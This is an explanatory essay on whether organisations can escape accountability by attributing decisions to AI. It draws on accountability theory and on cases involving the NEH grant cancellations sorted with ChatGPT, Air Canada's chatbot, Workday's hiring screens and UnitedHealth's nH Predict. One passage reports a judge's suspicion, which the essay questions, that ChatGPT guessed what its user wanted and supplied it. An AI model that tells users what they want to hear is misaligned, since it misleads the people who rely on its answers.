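# Can organisations escape accountability by attributing decisions to AI systems?

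## What does it mean for an organisation to be accountable for a decision?

In the narrow sense common in political science, an actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, such as a tax office or an insurance company. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or, more loosely, the press.

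Welfare agencies, grant-makers, employers and insurers now use computer systems to score, sort or refuse many applications. A decision is automated when the system wholly or mainly determines the outcome. Some organisations have answered complaints about such decisions by saying that the system made the choice, or that nobody can explain how it did. Whether that answer lets an organisation escape accountability depends on which forum hears it and what that forum has a right to demand.

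### Actor, forum and consequences

The definition above comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned. Now authorities must account to citizens. The word has also come to stand for nearly everything good in government, and Bovens compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

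Bovens sets out a checklist for accountability. An actor must have a relationship with a forum and be obliged, formally or informally, to explain and justify its conduct to that forum. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor must face possible consequences. An agency that publishes its computer code is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless a particular forum examines the code and can act on what it finds. Consulting the public before buying a system is participation rather than accountability, because an account is given after the conduct.

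Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on consequences because without them the actor is only volunteering information. They need not be legal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman often has no power to punish, but a critical report can lead parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

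An organisation is answerable for a decision when it is both obliged and able to give the reasons for it and respond to challenges to them. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability requires that the parties agree on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, and that the party that owes the account can provide it. An organisation that relies on a system it cannot explain may therefore be unable to give the explanation it still owes.

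Large organisations were hard to call to account long before they had computers. Bovens describes their conduct as often "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". For example, a rule may pass through committees and be applied by someone else after the people who wrote it have moved on. A forum facing this problem of "many hands" can treat the organisation itself as the actor, blame the head for the conduct of everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens thinks judging individuals is the fairest of these, but it requires the forum to find out who did what. Treating the organisation as the actor avoids that inquiry, which is why courts and auditors often do so. This approach was limited when Bovens wrote, because most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability.

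### Liability, reasons and two sorts of blame

Bovens sorts accountability by forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social). For automated decisions, sorting it by what the organisation owes is more useful, because an excuse for failing to meet one obligation may not apply to another.

Legal liability means that a court or tribunal can order a remedy, such as compensation. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous type, because the court works from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. A court does not always need a full explanation to find an organisation liable. If an agency refuses a payment that the law plainly grants, a court can order the agency to pay without learning how its software reached the wrong answer.

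A reason-giving requirement is a legal duty to state the grounds of a decision to a court, the person affected, or both. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability in three steps: an obligation to give reasons, then debate, then consequences. In that account, the obligation may also be moral or practical. An agency that correctly refuses someone can still breach the legal duty by failing to say why.

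In political accountability, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters, with the press as an informal forum at every stage. A minister can lose the job without being found personally at fault, because ministers take the blame for their departments.

Moral blame does not require an institution. According to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person deserves blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that moral responsibility overlaps with liability and accountability, and that philosophers still dispute the boundaries. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues for keeping everyday praise and blame separate from the rule-governed frameworks that organisations set up, because such frameworks can bring moral benefits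 that ordinary blame cannot. This separation matters because some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Even if they are right, someone may still owe compensation or an explanation. As Lechterman notes, a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did without being responsible for it.

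### Rules, scores and language models

How much an organisation can explain about a decision depends partly on the kind of system it uses. In a rule-based program, people write the rules, such as "refuse if the household's weekly income exceeds 400". These programs contain mistakes, sometimes serious ones, but a competent person with access to the code can trace a single case through it and find the rule that produced the refusal.

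Nobody writes the rule that a trained scoring model applies. Developers gather past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then scores each new application, and the organisation picks the cut-off. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes the human choices involved: people decide what the model should predict, which data to use and what type of model to train, then train many versions and keep the "best" by a measure such as average accuracy. A model with a dozen weights may fit on one page, where anyone can see what counted against an applicant, but if a model has many thousands of interacting weights, its developers can print every number and still be unable to tell the applicant why they got their score.

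A large language model is also a trained model, typically with billions of weights, but it is trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict text. An agency can give it an application and the official guidance, and ask for a recommendation or a draft letter. The model can also write fluent reasons for its recommendation, which makes the recommendation look easier to explain than a bare score. But those reasons are also predicted text, and they may not match the computation that produced the recommendation. The agency usually did not train the model. Large companies train general-purpose models that others adapt, and Cooper and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a mismatch between the general design and the particular use, in which case it is hard to say who was at fault. They regard tracing such harm as a solvable technical problem.

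A model is opaque when nobody can trace its output to reasons a person can check. This can result from complexity or from secrecy, for example when a supplier treats the model's workings as a trade secret. A court order or a contract can require the supplier to disclose a secret, but neither can make a very complex model simple. Even so, someone chose to use that model when a simpler one may have been available.

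### One refusal and four answers

Suppose Joan asks a welfare agency for help with her rent after an injury halves her working hours. The agency uses a scoring model bought from an outside vendor, and refuses anyone who scores below 45 out of 100. Joan scores 38, based on a payroll record from before her injury. A language model drafts the refusal letter. A caseworker with ninety such letters to clear that day clicks "approve", and the letter goes out under the printed name of the agency's head. Joan reads that her circumstances do not meet the criteria.

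Joan rings the caseworker, who tells her that the system decided. She writes to the agency's head, who replies that the model is too complex for anyone to explain her score, and that the vendor is responsible for how it works. The vendor answers that its product only makes recommendations, and that a member of the agency's staff approved this one, which sends Joan back to the caseworker.

When the agency answers that "the system decided", it puts a machine in the actor's place and leaves out its own acts. The agency bought the model, set the cut-off at 45 and made the score determine the outcome. The answer may accurately describe the cause, since the score did settle the matter, but the model cannot appear before a forum, pay compensation or lose a post.

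An agency that says "Nobody can explain it" does not dispute that it was the actor, but denies that an explanation is possible. How far this is true depends on the question. Perhaps nobody can say why the model produced 38 and not 48, but the agency can certainly say why it set the threshold at 45, which records it fed in, and what checks it made before trusting the scores. The effect of the answer also depends on the forum. It may reduce moral blame if the agency could not have known of the error, but where the agency has a duty to give reasons, the answer comes close to admitting a breach of that duty.

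The claim that the vendor is responsible may be partly true, for example if the vendor trained the model on poor data. The agency might then recover money from the vendor under their contract. But Joan is not a party to that contract. She applied to the agency, and how the two organisations divide the cost does not settle which of them owes her a decision and an explanation.

Sign-off is a person's approval of a system's output, and its value depends on what that person could see and do. Joan's caseworker saw a score and a finished letter, and had a few minutes for each. When the vendor answers that "a person approved it", it shifts responsibility to the agency. If the agency's head gave the same answer, responsibility would shift to the caseworker, who has the least control over the model.

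### From scapegoats to accountability sinks

Most of this was already familiar in 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote with three others, updates those barriers for trained models.

One barrier is many hands, the problem Bovens found in public bodies. It arises in software because many companies and engineers contribute to a product and borrow components from one another. The caseworker's answer to Joan is an example of a second barrier, using the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but intends nothing. The third is "bugs", errors that developers present as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible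 since 1996, because error really is built into statistical models. If tests indicate that a system for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time, its makers can describe any missed cancer as one of the errors they expected. The fourth is ownership without liability, the industry's habit of keeping the rights to its software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. The vendor's answer to Joan is partly an example of this. Human sign-off is not one of the four, and perhaps organisations turn to it once people have stopped accepting the others.

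The economist and former banking regulator Dan Davies named this wider pattern the "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine*, and the term has caught on. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he described it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". The 250bpm blog post *Accountability sinks* gives an example that involves no computer, in which a couple take turns doing the dishes each week. When one falls ill, the plates pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it is not their turn. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, concludes that organisations were already good at creating such sinks and that AI extends this ability.

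Davies began the book meaning to condemn all this, but changed course on realising that a modern economy cannot run on personal decisions alone. People want a judge to apply the written law, not a private preference. Likewise, if the benefits agency had no fixed criteria, Joan's rent would depend on who opened her file. So using a system is not a fault in itself. Davies looks at whether the people affected can still influence what the system does. In a passage that A Working Library quotes, Davies writes that a sink works by stopping their feedback from affecting how the system operates. Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it.

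By that law, the caseworker is accountable for rather little and the agency's head for a great deal, since the head can move the cut-off, correct the records or cancel the contract. That seems right, but if the law is taken literally, an agency could also reduce its accountability by signing away its power to alter the vendor's scores. Nissenbaum's view handles this case better, because on that view owners remain accountable after giving up control, as a dog's owner does after letting go of the lead.

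Davies and Bovens also differ on what needs to be put right. Davies told Salon that the broken link between the people at the bottom of a system and those who decide needs rebuilding more than accountability as such. An organisation can be held accountable without that link being repaired. Parliament could force out the agency's head over Joan's case, which would fully meet Bovens's last condition, while the model went on using the old payroll records.

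## Can a government body say that the AI made the choice?

Over three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and universities in the United States learned that they had lost grants worth over $100 million in total. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and philosophy. Two officials from outside the agency had drawn up the list of grants to cut, using ChatGPT for much of the sorting.

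In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, grantees and scholarly associations sued over the cancellations, and government lawyers suggested that the chatbot was responsible for any unlawful sorting. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that argument and declared the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The argument resembles the welfare agency's reply to Joan, except that here a court could put the officials under oath.

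### How two officials chose the grants

Congress created the NEH in 1965 and gave its chairperson the power to award grants, with advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Applications normally go through outside reviewers, staff and the council before the chair decides. The agency very rarely cancelled awards. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could recall only "a couple" of cases, and in those the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

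In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection to those subjects. The ratings did not themselves end any grant.

On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up by executive order to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had experience of government or running grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

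Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet and asked the same question about each: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither official read the grant applications.

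ChatGPT's answer was yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the ground that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. The answer was also yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for publishing the surviving laws of classical Rome. It was yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, on the ground that the programme "focuses on veterans".

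McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. The opinion cites little evidence for this beyond the weakness of the answers, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. The wording of the prompt may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity, and nobody had defined the limits of DEI for the model.

Fox copied the explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for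 cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. The court counted 1,057 cancelled grants that the process had flagged as DEI.

Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, with a typed McDonald signature that McDonald had not entered himself. One version told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The agency could not explain the decisions either. Its chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening". When lawyers later asked McDonald why certain grants had survived, he did not know.

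### "ChatGPT's doing"

According to McMahon's summary, the government's position was that any sorting by viewpoint was "ChatGPT's doing". In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government put it more mildly, saying that Fox "only used" the chatbot to draw out context from the descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". That sounds more like a claim that the model was a research aid than that it decided anything.

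Either version was hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence. The government maintained that McDonald had made the final decision, and in a separate filing it did not dispute that it had cancelled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI. If so, the government had its own reason for the cancellations, and ChatGPT had helped to apply it.

The judge relied on what the officials had done. DOGE staff selected the tool, wrote the prompt and set the test, which was whether a project related to DEI at all. They then adopted the results. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name any grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also said that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it classified projects as DEI.

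Fox also defended the results under oath. One cancelled grant would have funded a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction. ChatGPT had classified the film as DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". He said much the same about a film on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust. His testimony made it hard to present the model as the only source of the classifications.

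McMahon compared the government's excuse to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", and pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with AI-invented citations could say the same. The opinion then states a general rule that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

Under this rule, the government is responsible for an AI's answers if it adopts them, however carefully anyone checked them. The absence of review helped to prove that ChatGPT's answers had determined the outcome. But if Fox had studied every answer and agreed with it, the classifications would still have been the government's, and he would have had an even weaker excuse. The court also did not need to know how ChatGPT worked internally, because the test was written in plain English in the prompt, and each answer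 came with a sentence that often named the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about.

Discrimination would be harder to prove if the AI produced only a numerical score. Suppose an agency bought a scoring model that marked down projects about one ethnic group without being instructed to. On McMahon's reasoning, the scores would still be attributable to the agency. But the equal protection finding depended on explicit classifications. The opinion explains that a plaintiff who can show only that a policy falls more heavily on one group must also prove a discriminatory purpose. So attributing a model's output to an agency does not by itself make that output unlawful.

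### Twenty-seven documents

The plaintiffs did not know at first that their case involved AI. The judge's preliminary ruling of July 2025, *NEH Order 7 25 2025* (2025), describes identical emails "purportedly signed" by McDonald, sent at the request of DOGE representatives. At that point the court did not know about ChatGPT and knew little about how DOGE had worked. It temporarily blocked the cancellations because they probably violated the First Amendment, but it thought the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority.

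The government then had to produce the administrative record, meaning the materials that decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. It produced 27 documents, all generated by the NEH. None showed how the grants were selected or who applied the criteria. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. A court must judge an agency on the reasons it actually had, and these documents did not contain those reasons. The order required the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence from everyone who had taken part.

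About 3,700 more documents followed. They revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT for the first time, and showed that earlier assurances of a complete record were false. Without the order, ChatGPT's role would probably have stayed hidden, since the notices did not mention it and even the acting chair had not known. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), after which the case is named, has published a list of the exhibits, which includes McDonald's January 2026 deposition. In March the judge let the scholarly groups repost videos of the DOGE staff's testimony, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*. With the videos available, the public could also question the officials' account.

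Some evidence may be lost for good. The three men had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs asked for sanctions. The judge refused, finding no proof that the officials had meant to keep evidence from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, but if the prompts had existed only in deleted messages, the outcome might have been different.

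The new evidence most clearly affected the question of authority. Ten months after doubting the claim about authority, the same judge wrote that the record allowed "only one conclusion", that DOGE had made the decisions.

### The grounds of the ruling

The court did not decide the plaintiffs' arbitrary-and-capricious claim, which was that the agency acted without a reasoned explanation. It ruled on three other grounds, which Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports correctly. Some reports describe the decision as an arbitrary-and-capricious ruling, an understandable mistake because the opinion lists that claim first among the plaintiffs' arguments and spends pages on answers that make no sense.

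The cancellations violated the First Amendment because they penalised grantees for views that officials associated with DEI and for receiving their awards under President Biden. Many of the labels were wrong, but this made no difference because the officials had acted on the viewpoints they perceived. The cancellations also violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the federal government's power to treat people differently by race, religion or sex. They were also *ultra vires* (beyond the officials' legal powers) because no statute gave DOGE any authority over NEH grants.

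On that last ground, the government relied on McDonald's signature on the notices and his testimony that he "was the final decider". McMahon gave the testimony no weight because McDonald's own emails contradicted it and DOGE had overruled him. The judge called his signature a "fig leaf". If someone else has already made a decision, it does not become the decision of the person the law names just because that person signs it. The ruling may be vulnerable on this point on appeal. McMahon decided the case without a trial, which is proper only if no important fact is in genuine dispute, and the government can argue that McDonald's testimony created such a dispute.

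This ground concerns DOGE's power, not ChatGPT's. If McDonald had run the same prompt and chosen to cancel the same grants, the plaintiffs would have needed a different argument about authority, but the constitutional grounds would have remained. The court did not say how far a lawful decision-maker may rely on a machine.

The court left the arbitrary-and-capricious claim undecided because the parties disputed which court should hear the case. The Tucker Act sends larger contract claims against the United States to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order officials to undo a decision. The government argued that a cancelled grant is a broken contract, so the whole case belonged there. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had strengthened that argument for claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that supplies the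 arbitrary-and-capricious test. The Authors Guild, which brought a parallel case with several grantees, conceded that these orders "appear to foreclose" its APA claims but reserved the right to raise them on appeal.

The plaintiffs therefore sought judgment on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. McMahon found that those claims were not really about contracts, because the rights came from the Constitution and statutory limits, and the plaintiffs wanted the court to cancel the notices, not to award damages. The judge therefore kept the case and left the APA claims for the Supreme Court to clarify. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that it had won summary judgment "on all counts". This is true of the claims in the motion, but the motion did not cover the APA claims.

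The choice of claims matters for anyone who hopes to use the case to challenge another automated decision. These plaintiffs could point to discrimination and to officials with no legal power. Suppose instead that an agency's own head asks a chatbot which grants duplicate one another, and it wrongly lists a grant for an orchestra's tape archive. The grantee would have a sound complaint about poor reasoning, but probably no claim that the agency discriminated by viewpoint or that the official lacked legal power. This court did not decide a complaint about poor reasoning, which is the kind that best fits a careless use of AI.

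### What the ruling settles

The order covers the plaintiffs and a certified class of other grantees. The government must rescind the notices and may not cancel the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. It may still act against a particular grant for a lawful reason.

The ruling does not guarantee payment. The law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) says that the court ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants, which in practice means treating the cancellations as void and not reallocating the money because of them. The opinion states that it does not require immediate payment or decide whether anyone has a contractual right to the funds. The judge took the same position in 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

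The ruling comes from a district court, the lowest general court in the federal system, so other judges may find its reasoning on ChatGPT persuasive but do not have to follow it. Because the rule concerns government action under the Constitution, it also does not directly apply to an employer or insurer that makes the same excuse.

As of November 2026, the case was before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says in its summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, that the court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection. The ACLS had filed an earlier appeal in August 2025 against the order that dismissed some of its claims. If the Second Circuit endorses the rule that AI output the government adopts is the government's own, federal district courts in New York, Connecticut and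 Vermont will have to apply it. The court could also uphold the judgment on another ground without addressing ChatGPT.

Two other grants cases bear on the outcome. In *Thakur v. Trump*, which McMahon had cited for the proposition that support for DEI is a viewpoint, a lower court restored hundreds of grants to University of California researchers. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 2026, according to the newsletter Meeting the Moment's *Year 2, Week 47* (2026). The researchers' win stands, but the refusal does not mean that the justices agree with it. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August another federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that it could not force agencies to pay them out. If the NEH does not pay, its grantees may have to sue again, for breach of contract, in the Court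 of Federal Claims.

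## Can a company say that its AI system acted on its own?

When a customer or job applicant complains, a company that blames its AI system has to defend that excuse under private law, the rules by which one person or firm can claim money from another. Courts developed most of those rules in cases about employees, animals and machinery, and the rules do not require that whatever caused the damage be capable of blame.

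### Four grounds for making a company pay

A company is negligent when it owes someone a duty of care, takes less care than a reasonable company would, and so causes harm. If a machine caused the harm, the court examines how people tested it, what they used it for and whether they monitored it.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The doctrine is hard to apply to software, because a program is not an employee and cannot break a legal duty.

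In the law of agency, one person or firm (the agent) can bind another (the principal) by acting on its behalf within the agent's authority. Software is not a legal person, so courts have generally treated it as a tool of whoever uses it. But the company that supplies the software is a legal person and may itself be an agent.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that its defective product causes. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm but not carelessness. Plaintiffs sometimes allege both negligence and defective design. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit in which the parents of a student who died by suicide make both allegations against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

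A machine's independence is not in itself a defence in any of these four areas. A company that says its system acted alone is in effect denying something the plaintiff has to prove, such as carelessness or a causal link.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot advised that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the refund within a week, but did not receive it. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

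The Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body in British Columbia, heard the dispute. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), records the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Air Canada did not explain why. Taken literally, the argument would also mean the airline was not liable for what its human staff tell customers, although agency law generally makes a company responsible for such statements.

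Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces a BBC article that attributes the words about a separate entity to the airline, though they are Rivers's paraphrase of its argument.

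Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The award was C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does not bind any court, and neither side had much legal representation, as Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers could find the airline careless without examining how the chatbot worked. An airline that presented test results and a record of corrections would have had a better argument that it took reasonable care, but it would still have struggled to deny that the chatbot was its own.

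### California's ban on the defence

California has since ruled out the argument by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that the plaintiff blames for a harm from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and its starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which probably excludes a simple program with hand-written rules.

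Legislators acted before the courts did. The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an Assembly analysis, describes the defence as untested and says that companies facing lawsuits over AI had instead relied on free speech, on Section 230 (the federal law that shields online platforms), or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof. No published ruling appears to have applied the statute by early December 2026.

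The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego (2025) co-sponsored the bill. In a letter to the governor, it pointed out that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could sue only the AI would get nothing.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability. With the California Chamber of Commerce, it warned that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. The Senate then added a clause that addresses much of this by allowing defendants to raise any other defence, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else shares the fault.

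A developer in a California court therefore cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what it did. Both arguments could rest on the same engineer's testimony. The ban will matter most where a company has taken few precautions and has few other defences. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case.

Other states may go further for some kinds of claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

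### The vendor as the employer's agent

It was more obvious which company to sue in the Air Canada case than in Derek Mobley's. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that ran on software from one vendor, Workday. He says every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

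Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

Lin starts from the statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview. If they hand that task to an outside firm, the firm is their agent for this purpose and can itself be liable. This applies whether the firm uses staff or software to screen résumés, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not at how the agent performed it.

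The theory does not apply to every vendor. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections takes part in the decision.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, which employers then use without knowing that it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Without agency liability, then, apparently nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Lin concluded that Workday's position would let companies escape liability by saying they had handed hiring to "someone else (or here, artificial intelligence)".

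In the order, Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would make a valid claim. Lin rejected the separate theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Workday screens candidates but does not find them. Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent, so a company cannot defeat them by arguing that its model has no prejudices. They therefore suit software better than the equal protection claim in the humanities-grants case did.

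The case has since become very large. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective of applicants aged 40 or over, for which Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive.

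A June 2026 ruling went further on state law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday had argued that its liability in California depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activity. Workday maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

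On 10 November 2026 Workday made two filings asking Judge Lin to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, and describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Mills says the hearing on the collective is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

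Agency may not be the only way to divide responsibility between a vendor and a user. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's, considered a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. According to Mealey's (2026), the court held that the assistant's user accesses Amazon's website, and that neither Perplexity nor the assistant does. The judges stressed that the holding was limited, and it concerned website access, not discrimination. A vendor could still cite it to argue that customers act through its product, whereas Mobley's theory is that the vendor acts for its customers.

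### An insurer that promised a doctor

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, cannot blame an outside vendor for nH Predict, because its subsidiary naviHealth developed the system. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off care that doctors had said was necessary, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

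In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims against UnitedHealth. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the federal health programme for older people, and federal law overrides most state-law claims about how insurers run them. He allowed two claims to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could compare that promise with what happened without ruling on whether Medicare should have paid for a patient's care.

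For these claims, an insurer that said "the AI decided" would come close to admitting liability. It has to argue that people decided, and the dispute is then over whether hurried human approval counts as a decision. The claims also depend on the wording of the policies. An insurer that told its members plainly that software might decide their insurance claims would be harder to sue for breaking a promise, though regulators might still object.

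### Who pays in the end

Companies that buy AI systems usually divide the risk with the vendor by contract. In an indemnity, one firm promises to reimburse the other for certain claims. In a disclaimer, the vendor refuses to promise that the system will be accurate. The contract often also caps what the vendor can owe.

Suppose a supermarket chain rejects job applicants with a vendor's scoring model, and a court orders the chain to pay them $2 million. If the vendor has promised to cover such claims up to $500,000, the chain can recover that much and must pay the other $1.5 million itself. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the chain may recover nothing. In either case, the chain owes the applicants the full $2 million because they, like Joan, are not parties to its contract with the vendor. Lin's order quotes a 1978 Supreme Court footnote on the same point, that an employer cannot avoid its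 responsibilities by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells".

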